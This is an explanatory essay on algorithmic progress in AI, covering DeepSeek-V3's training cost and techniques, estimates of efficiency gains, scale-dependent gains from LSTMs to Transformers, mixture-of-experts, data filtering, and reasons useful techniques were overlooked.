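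V3 certainly used little compute for its quality. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. If only active parameters count, the approximation C ≈ 6ND gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, or 11.5 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3. V3 did better than Llama in DeepSeek's own evaluation.

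### The techniques in V3

In an ordinary (dense) Transformer, every parameter helps to process every token. Most of the parameters belong to feed-forward networks, one in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these with many separate networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. If u is the layer's input, its output is

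u + Σ g_i × FFN_i(u),

where FFN_i is expert i and g_i is its score, set to zero for every expert the router did not choose. The general idea dates from 1991, and researchers applied it to large language models in 2017.

Early Transformers of this kind often had 8 or 16 experts per layer and used one or two for each token. In January 2024, *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) proposed splitting the experts into smaller ones and using more of them at once. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts can choose among 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router can pick 8 of 64 with the same amount of arithmetic, which gives 4.4 billion combinations. The paper also kept some experts switched on for every token, to hold common knowledge that each of the other experts would otherwise have to learn.

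DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, using about 40% of the computation, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.5. In a preliminary test at 145 billion parameters, the mixture-of-experts model needed 28.5% of the computation, a gain of 3.5. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training at 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama.

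Compressing the attention memory makes the model cheaper to run. When a language model writes, each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the program keeps a key-value cache, which holds a key and a value (two lists of numbers) for each earlier token. Each layer has many attention heads, which respond to different features of the text, and in the original Transformer each head had its own keys and values. A 2019 method let all the heads share one set, which saved memory but made the model worse.

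DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list. It appeared in May 2024 with the company's V2 model. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the length of the list as 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position. With V3's 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up

61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes.

Llama needs 516,096 bytes of memory per token, although its attention heads already share keys and values in groups. For a text of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek's model needs 9 gigabytes and Llama needs 66.

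DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory, and Nvidia's chips can process them up to twice as fast. They also cover a narrow range, so DeepSeek gave every small block of values its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, Zhao and colleagues found that this method worsened the results by less than 0.25%. IBM researchers had trained networks with 8-bit numbers in 2018, and Nvidia's chips have supported 8-bit training since 2022.

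The remaining problem was communication, because V3's experts are spread over many chips and tokens have to travel to them and back in every layer. DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips calculate on one batch while the network carries another. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines and sent the token to each machine only once. A token whose eight experts were on eight machines would have needed at least twice the traffic.

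| Technique | Earlier form | DeepSeek's version | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | 1991, and 2017 for large language models | January 2024 | 2.5 to 3.5 times less training compute than a dense model |
| Compressed attention memory | 2019, shared keys and values | May 2024 | 7.3 times less memory per token than Llama 3.1 405B |
| 8-bit training | 2018 | December 2024 | Half the memory and up to twice the speed of 16-bit |
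| Overlapped communication | 2018 | December 2024 | No separate figure |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2020 | December 2024 | Text generation 1.8 times faster |

The two techniques that saved the most had therefore been public for eight months or more when Nvidia's shares fell.

### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip). It assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost at $5.576 million. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

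Llama also took 11.5 times as much arithmetic, which accounts for the whole difference in GPU-hours. The two companies got nearly the same amount of arithmetic out of each chip in an hour, about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. It has the same computing power as the H100s that Meta used, but slower links. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and overlapped communication made up for the slower links and for the extra traffic that the model's experts create, but gave it no visible advantage over Meta in work per GPU-hour.

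The $5.6 million covers only the official training run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated at the time, earlier research and ablations. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. Developing the compressed attention memory alone took a team several months.

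DeepSeek later reported that R1 cost $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at the same $2 per hour. This covers only the additional training that turned V3 into R1, and again excludes failed experiments. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal how many chips the company really had. The compute it later reported was about 5% of V3's.

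### Four explanations for the low cost

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, responded to the excitement within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that V3 was an expected point on an existing trend. He guessed that the efficiency gains developers find, which he calls compute multipliers, together amounted to about 4× a year, up from the estimate of 1.68× a year his team published in 2020.

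Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its leading model at the time, for "a few $10M's" 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote. On his trend, an equally good model should by then have been three to four times cheaper to train. Amodei also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of 2 in training compute, so a model of V3's quality should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million, V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper.

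V3 therefore fits the trend, although Amodei was a competitor and campaigned for stricter export controls. The fit is looser if progress was slower than his figure of 4× a year, which Byrnes disputes. Amodei thought the American models that V3 came close to were 7 to 10 months older. If progress over that gap was 2.5× a year, with the same allowance for lower quality, V3 should have been 3.4 to 4.3 times cheaper than Sonnet. That is at the low end of the range.

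Another explanation is that DeepSeek found its savings because it was short of chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. Amodei disagreed, saying that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies and that export controls were not the main reason it innovated.

Scarcity explains some of the engineering. The H800's links between chips in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100, and Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek therefore avoided one common way of dividing the training work among chips. The limit of four machines per token has a different cause, which is that links between machines are only about a quarter as fast as even the H800's links within a machine. But small experts and compressed attention memory save compute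 and memory on any chip. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the restrictions. Having few chips gives a company more reason to look for such savings, but a company with many chips can also use the savings to train a better model for the same money.

The savings could also have come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model and so benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities after training with 3% of the teacher's compute. V3 may have benefited in this way from the answers by OpenAI's models in its web data.

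Distillation cannot have reduced the arithmetic per token, which depends only on V3's design, but it could have made V3 better than its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would otherwise allow. If small experts reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 3.5, a dense model as good as V3 would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta used roughly three times that. Better data, distillation and better training choices have to account for the remaining factor of 3, unless the experts saved more compute at V3's size than in the 2024 tests. Nobody has published a version of V3 trained without the AI-written text, so how much distillation contributed is unknown.

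The dates suggest that DeepSeek did not suddenly tap an unexploited stock of algorithmic improvements, and there is also evidence that other companies were already using them. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that three to five other laboratories had used many of the same techniques well. Patel and colleagues add that leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, and that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. Much of the public's surprise in January 2025 came from learning that these methods were in use at all.

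The evidence still supports a weaker version of the idea. Meta had far more money than DeepSeek, but it trained its largest model of 2024 without a mixture-of-experts design, which its researchers said they avoided to keep training stable. A leading company therefore didn't use a well-known method that improves efficiency by at least two or three times. A steady trend also doesn't rule out an overhang, because it shows how fast developers are using up the available improvements but not how many are left.

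### DeepSeek since V3

DeepSeek kept V3's basic design for over a year. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the full version of the larger model, V4-Pro, in August, according to its release notes (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps the small experts almost unchanged but has new attention layers and modified residual connections, and is trained with a newer optimizer, Muon.

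Most of the savings again come when the model runs on long texts. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

DeepSeek used more compute to train V4-Pro than V3. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA, and SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. Those figures imply at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times as much as V3. DeepSeek spent its savings on a better model, as Amodei had predicted companies would.

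In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which shares parts of the cache between layers and stores it in 4-bit numbers (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). This matters most for agents, which repeatedly read the same long documents. Franzen (2026) calculates in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that reading a stored text of 500,000 tokens a hundred times costs $0.15 with V4.1-Flash, $20 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

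Those differences are in price, which can differ from cost. The $0.15 applies outside peak hours, and DeepSeek charges double at peak times for the same computation. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares this to how electricity companies manage demand. Patel and colleagues thought that in early 2025 DeepSeek was selling its models at cost to win customers.

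Future comparisons may also have to account for a change of chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chips run AI models well but still struggle with training. But TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese press report from November that DeepSeek will train its next model on Huawei chips.

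### How to take a price fall apart

Several causes usually contribute to a fall in the price of AI, and their effects multiply:

old price / new price = algorithms × engineering × data × hardware × margins.

Each factor needs its own comparison:

- For hardware, compare what a dollar of rented computing could do at each date.
- For engineering, compare the share of a chip's top speed that developers actually achieve.
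- For data, including distillation, train the same design on old and new text.
- For algorithms, train old and new designs on the same text.
- For profit margins, compare what several companies charge to run the same open model. Margins matter only for prices that customers pay, not for the cost of a training run.

Efficiency gains are easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' top speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate. When its engineers get back to 60%, they make the chips 1.5 times more productive, but an estimate that counted the new chips at 60% already includes that gain.

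The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 is a useful case because both the original and the later cost are public. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, for a total of $43,008. Karpathy's nanochat matched it in three hours on eight H100 chips for $73. The table breaks down the fall using Byrnes's tentative guesses and gives the yearly rate each implies over seven years.

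| Source of the saving | Factor | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Engineering | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| All together | 600 | 2.5 |

In 2019, Google charged $8 an hour for a board of four TPU v3 chips with a top speed of 420 trillion operations per second. The H100s used for nanochat cost about $3 an hour each and reach 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. The hardware factor is therefore 6.2, the ratio of operations per dollar at top speed.

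The split between data and algorithms is less certain, but it has some support from Patel and Han, who found gains of 12.0 times from newer data and 3.7 times from newer designs. These multiply to 44, close to the 40 from Byrnes's guesses. Both comparisons used tests of knowledge and reasoning, which favour carefully chosen educational text. Better data would probably matter less if the models were compared on loss alone.

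Better learning algorithms and engineering together account for a factor of 12.5. Byrnes calculates that Amodei's 4× a year, sustained for seven years, would be about 16,000×, and does not find this credible. But Amodei offered 4× only as the current rate and thought progress had sped up. GPT-2 is also a small model, and a technique whose gain grows with compute would add little at that size.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

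Comparing models released in the last few years gives much higher rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through their compute and release dates. The median line falls by 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the more trustworthy levels falls by about 60×. Overall, MIRI expected a fall of 20× in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

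Trend lines through so few models can give absurd results. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Epoch AI guesses that the actual rate is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. A comparison between GPT-3 and one of OpenAI's small open models, released five years later and trained with the same compute, suggests only 2× to 5×.

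Gundlach and colleagues estimated in another 2025 study that the efficiency of running models improves by about 3× a year. They used only open models, to limit the effect of profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Byrnes accepts the figure but thinks distillation explains most of it, because small models improve as the large ones they learn from improve.

The 3× and 16–60× figures measure different kinds of efficiency, and developers can trade one for the other. A developer who halves the number of parameters and uses four times as much text doubles the training compute but halves the compute needed to run the model per token. Reasoning training does the opposite. It raises scores with little extra training compute but makes each answer much longer. This is one reason training efficiency could appear to improve much faster than running efficiency after 2024.

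Catch-up estimates also count only the compute used to train the new model. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP learns from the answers of one trained with 10^26, the estimate leaves out the larger amount. Distillation can therefore quickly reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but, as Epoch AI notes, it does not let a developer with the largest existing budget go beyond what that budget already achieved. A catch-up rate of 60× is therefore not the rate at which researchers discover better algorithms, and some of it would disappear if there were no stronger model to learn from.

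## How much known techniques gain at small and at large compute

Measured efficiency can rise even in years without discoveries, because some old techniques save more compute as training runs grow. Such techniques are also harder to discover with little compute. Suppose a technique cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by 5% in a small run and by 90% in a very large one. A researcher who could only do small runs would have no reason to keep it, since chance differences between runs easily hide a 5% saving. If the technique is then discovered late, the delay is due to compute gating, even if the technique takes only a few lines of code.

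### How a steeper loss curve makes the gain grow

The largest known example is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. It was the usual design for language models until the Transformer appeared in 2017. A Transformer's attention layers can access every earlier token directly.

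For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget C:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C:

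gain = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 × C^0.39.

The gain grows 2.4-fold each time the compute budget grows tenfold. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every budget. The gains in the table are approximate because the exponents are rounded.

| Compute (FLOP) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
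| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.73 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.09 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 3,200 |

The gain grows about 200-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the gap between the losses stays near 0.6. The LSTM's curve flattens, so the LSTM needs far more compute to close the same gap at the bottom than at the top.

In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge gives two reasons why LSTMs scale badly. They must fit everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, and their gradients must pass back through every token, so the gradients vanish over long texts much as they do over many layers. Attention removes both limits. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so longer texts might show a wider gap between LSTMs and transformers.

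### The 22,000-fold gain to be explained

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) contains a widely used estimate of algorithmic progress. The researchers fitted a statistical model to over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain for the period at about 22,000×. A halving time of 14 months would make it about 300×, and one of 5 months about 9 million×.

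The statistical model treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's objection that this simplification could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× gain one technique at a time. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

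| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block of layers | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function for the units | GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
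| Cosine decay of the learning rate | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than a factor of 2, and their combined gain is smaller than their product. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but when the researchers reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule at once, the measured factor was only 1.33. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted factor is 21.7 and the measured one was 7.9. The researchers suggest that an old component does more harm in a modern system than it did in its original one. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, since comparing individual training runs instead of curves fitted through many runs gives 2.7 for the early and modern Transformers and 5.9 for the whole path.

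The paper multiplies the 7.9 by rough estimates from other people's work: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Extending the curves to 2023

They conclude that most of the missing factor appears only in large runs. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they treat as typical for 2023, the fitted curves and the estimate for mixture-of-experts give a total gain of 3,360×. Because the factors multiply, the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

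| Change | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From an LSTM to a Transformer sized by the 2020 recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text in 2022 | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88%. The 3.7 for rebalancing is probably too high, given the corrected Chinchilla constants, but this does not affect the 88%. Gundlach and colleagues get the 352 by dividing the full gain from an LSTM to a well-balanced Transformer by the gain from rebalancing, so a lower figure for rebalancing would raise the 352 in proportion.

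If they are right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from growing computing budgets. The training compute of notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year. Even if researchers had stopped inventing after the modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts, its gain over an LSTM would have kept rising by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer, which the calculation fixes at a factor of 2, would not have risen at all. An annual rate of algorithmic progress is therefore hard to interpret unless the older method used as the baseline is stated.

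The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest Transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the 6ND approximation, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Epoch AI said that an earlier version, which went up to 10^23 FLOP, extrapolated "heroically". It pointed out that the effect of scale might itself change with scale, and that the study relied on the literature for its estimate of the gain from better data and left out post-training.

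Small errors in the slopes also have large effects. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. ICML's listed abstract for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930×, twice the current figure. The researchers treat the exponents of the early and modern Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, as nearly the same. That difference alone would almost double the modern version's gain between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the main gap, since few people have studied how to scale them. The 88% share is less sensitive to these errors than the total, and the two scale-dependent changes kept a majority of the logarithmic gain in every variant of the 25% test.

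Even the full 3,360× falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small techniques or an error in the slopes could explain the gap.

### What small experiments could have shown

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides advances into compute-independent ones, such as layer normalization, which help even small models, and compute-dependent ones, which bring little benefit or even do harm until training runs are large. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several techniques on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on a chip, gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson puts the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times in large models and guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical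 total. But the team tested only one model size, which cannot show how a gain changes with size, so the classification depends mostly on which models in the literature used which technique.

Multi-query attention, a 2019 method in which attention heads share keys and values, is one of Josephson's clearer cases. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefit was hard to see until models grew.

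Millidge's example of QK-norm is even better. Attention layers turn scores into weights by taking exponentials, so a token whose score is higher by 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight. Scores vary more in large models, and with low-precision numbers the exponentials can overflow and make training unstable. QK-norm prevents this by normalizing the query and key vectors that produce each score. According to *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, this simple change hardly affects the loss of a small model but is vital for stable training at scale. Someone who had tried it only on a small Transformer could reasonably have discarded it.

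The Transformer fits the pattern less well than Josephson suggests. At 10^16 FLOP, its fitted loss is already 0.56 below the LSTM's, which is far too large a gap to be chance. A good graphics card in 2012 could do 10^12 operations a second, enough to finish such a run in about three hours. But the original Transformer also relied on Adam, residual connections and layer normalization, which date from 2014, 2015 and 2016. It therefore seems that the Transformer didn't arrive until 2017 because its prerequisites were missing, and that researchers had little time to overlook it once they were available. The small text datasets that researchers used as benchmarks before then might also have hidden some of its advantage.

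A small experiment can reveal a steeper slope before the gain becomes large. Tom Davidson, who helped introduce the compute-equivalent gain, argues against Josephson that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer laboratories can afford frontier runs. The LSTM comparison supports his point about extrapolation, since Gundlach and colleagues found the difference in slope with eight chips in three days. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, which is vast by the standards of a few years ago. Extrapolation can also overstate gains. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

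Researchers with small computers therefore had fairly little to gain from the known techniques. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. A long list of late discoveries seems weaker evidence of neglect when the gains are measured at the compute budgets researchers had at the time.

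Larger compute budgets may still replenish the supply of undiscovered techniques. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes sets of techniques that become worthwhile only above some amount of compute, so each increase adds a set that few people have searched. Larger budgets also make good techniques harder to miss. At today's budgets, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice. Forethought draws no firm conclusion about how much remains to be found, because a new set may not resemble the earlier ones.

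### Mixture-of-experts

Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts a fixed gain of 2, which is probably too low for current designs. In 2022, Clark and colleagues found that the advantage over dense models shrinks with size and eventually disappears. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) traced this result, which was wrong for large models, to training every model on 130 billion tokens regardless of its size.

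When Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of training text and used smaller experts, a dense model needed 20 times more compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP. Their curves imply a gain of more than 40 times beyond 10^25 FLOP, but this is a long extrapolation from models with at most 3.7 billion parameters. The gain would only double as compute rises 100,000-fold, while the Transformer's gain over the LSTM would rise almost 90-fold over the same range.

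For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They also found a gain that grows with compute, but it was smaller, at just over 7 times for 10^22 FLOP. To check this prediction, they trained a model that has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them for each token. After a trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text with about seven times as much computation.

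The gain may not grow with compute for every design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that adding experts can mainly change the constants in a scaling law and leave the exponents unchanged, which would keep the gain roughly fixed. The 20-fold and 7-fold estimates also differ too much to establish the size of the gain. Designs with many small experts began to spread only in 2024, so they cannot explain much of the progress up to 2023.

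### Gains from better data

In Patel and Han's experiment with year-by-year datasets and model designs, the gain at 10^19 FLOP was 12.0 from data and 3.7 from designs. Their 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on far more of the web and used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

As with the ablations, the gains from newer data and newer design do not multiply. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year from the newest data and design, or about 15× over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44×. This weakens the apparent agreement with Byrnes's guess that data and algorithms together made GPT-2 40 times cheaper to equal.

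Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model research mattered less. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping gradients stable and saving memory and bandwidth. Their newest design includes QK-norm, for example, but an experiment with small models showed almost no gain from it.

Researchers could have detected the gains from better data on a modest budget. In 2019, a board of TPU v3 chips from Google cost $8 an hour. Running at 40% of its top speed, it could have done 10^19 operations in about 17 hours, for roughly $130. A few thousand dollars would have paid for dozens of comparisons between filters, if suitable examples for training the classifiers already existed.

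*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), also by Millidge, explains why the choice of text has such a large effect. A model first learns the patterns that are common in its training text, and needs more parameters and more training to learn the rare ones. From ordinary web text, it learns the patterns of forum posts and celebrity gossip long before those of difficult mathematics. Text selected for mathematics and programming brings those skills "closer to the surface", where a much smaller model can learn them. Millidge thinks this kind of selection accounts for much of the apparent progress in AI, and cites Alibaba's Qwen3, which far outperforms Meta's older Llama 2 despite an almost identical design.

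Epoch AI finds this plausible because model designs have changed too little to explain its estimate of software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so gains of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data. However, Epoch AI is unsure whether this fits the estimates, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

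Some of the gain comes from matching the training text to the test. A model trained on text that resembles exam questions will do better on exams but may know less about whatever that text leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other, although the team that ran it claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

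Filtering may stop helping when compute is plentiful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took 670 million random tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They repeatedly trained models of several sizes on the filtered and unfiltered text. With 15 million parameters, four of the filters looked permanently better than no filter. With 330 million or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled.

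Filtering spares a small model material it lacks the capacity to learn, but it leaves a large model with less to learn from. The amount of compute at which filtering stops helping depends on the size of the archive. Mohri and colleagues, who tested only dense models without post-training, project that this point is near 10^30 FLOP for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl collected before 2023. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. Filtering should therefore remain useful for now, but it probably helps the largest models less than the 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP suggests.

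Whether data work counts as part of an algorithmic overhang depends on where the text comes from. Anybody could download Common Crawl in 2019, and cleaning it took labour and many small experiments but hardly any new ideas. The gain from cleaning it was available and largely unused, so it is a better candidate for a neglected improvement than most of the celebrated changes in model design. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that automated researchers could run such experiments too. But the gain from cleaning the same archive is limited. When companies pay experts to write out their reasoning, they are buying new data that they could not have obtained by making better use of the data they already had.

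## Why useful techniques were overlooked

One can tell whether a technique was neglected, needed more compute than was available, or lacked a prerequisite by imagining that someone takes the finished technique back to the earlier date and tries it there. Whether it works depends on what else they can bring, such as more compute or the missing prerequisite.

| Cause of the delay | Nothing else | Modern compute | Modern data, software and other techniques |
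|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Works | Works | Works |
| Compute gating | Fails or costs too much | Works | Fails or costs too much |
| Missing prerequisite | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Compute and a prerequisite both missing | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 digit recognizer, shifted training images and dropout worked with the original network and amount of data, which suggests that researchers had overlooked these techniques.

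A time traveller who took a technique back to an earlier date would have an advantage over researchers of the time, because he would already know the right settings. A technique that works at once with suitable starting weights and step sizes might fail repeatedly without them. The finished technique might therefore have worked at the earlier date even if nobody living then could have got it to work.

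### How general methods lose the early rounds

The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, tries to explain why nearly everyone, gwern included, had dismissed neural networks. The argument has five steps:

1. While computers are weak and datasets small, researchers get the best results by building their own knowledge of a problem into the program.
2. Neural networks contain little such knowledge and must learn almost everything from data. They therefore do worst at this stage, although they would gain the most from more compute.
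3. Money and people go to the methods that currently work better.
4. Neural networks need many failed trials before anyone finds the right combination of techniques. Without funding nobody runs those trials, and the poor record puts off investors even as the cost falls.
5. Eventually hardware is so cheap that people with almost no budget can run the trials themselves. So much unused computing power has built up by then that their success looks sudden.

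The first two steps relate to the "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning* describes the debate that followed as one between brute-force computation and human ingenuity. gwern adds that methods built on human knowledge win at first, which hides the general method's promise.

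gwern describes the result as a Catch-22. With the right techniques, people could have built impressive demonstrations years earlier on the supercomputers of the time. But they could have found those techniques only by running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and nobody would have paid for that. By the definition used here, the first half of this claim describes an overhang, since the machines existed and the techniques would have run on them. The second half explains why the overhang lasted. To use it up, someone had to pay for the failures as well as for the final success.

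gwern therefore sees no plausible history in which neural networks triumph decades earlier. Backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because there was hardly anything to train with it. Researchers had plenty of good ideas but no results to show which of them were good.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the experiments in the papers that introduced them. By this estimate, about half needed no more compute than training GPT-2. Nine needed almost none, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight good graphics cards from 2012 could have done in about two months.

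Demonstrating a technique often takes little compute for someone who already has it. Barnett's figures don't show how much compute it took to find the technique, because they exclude unpublished failures, earlier research that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale.

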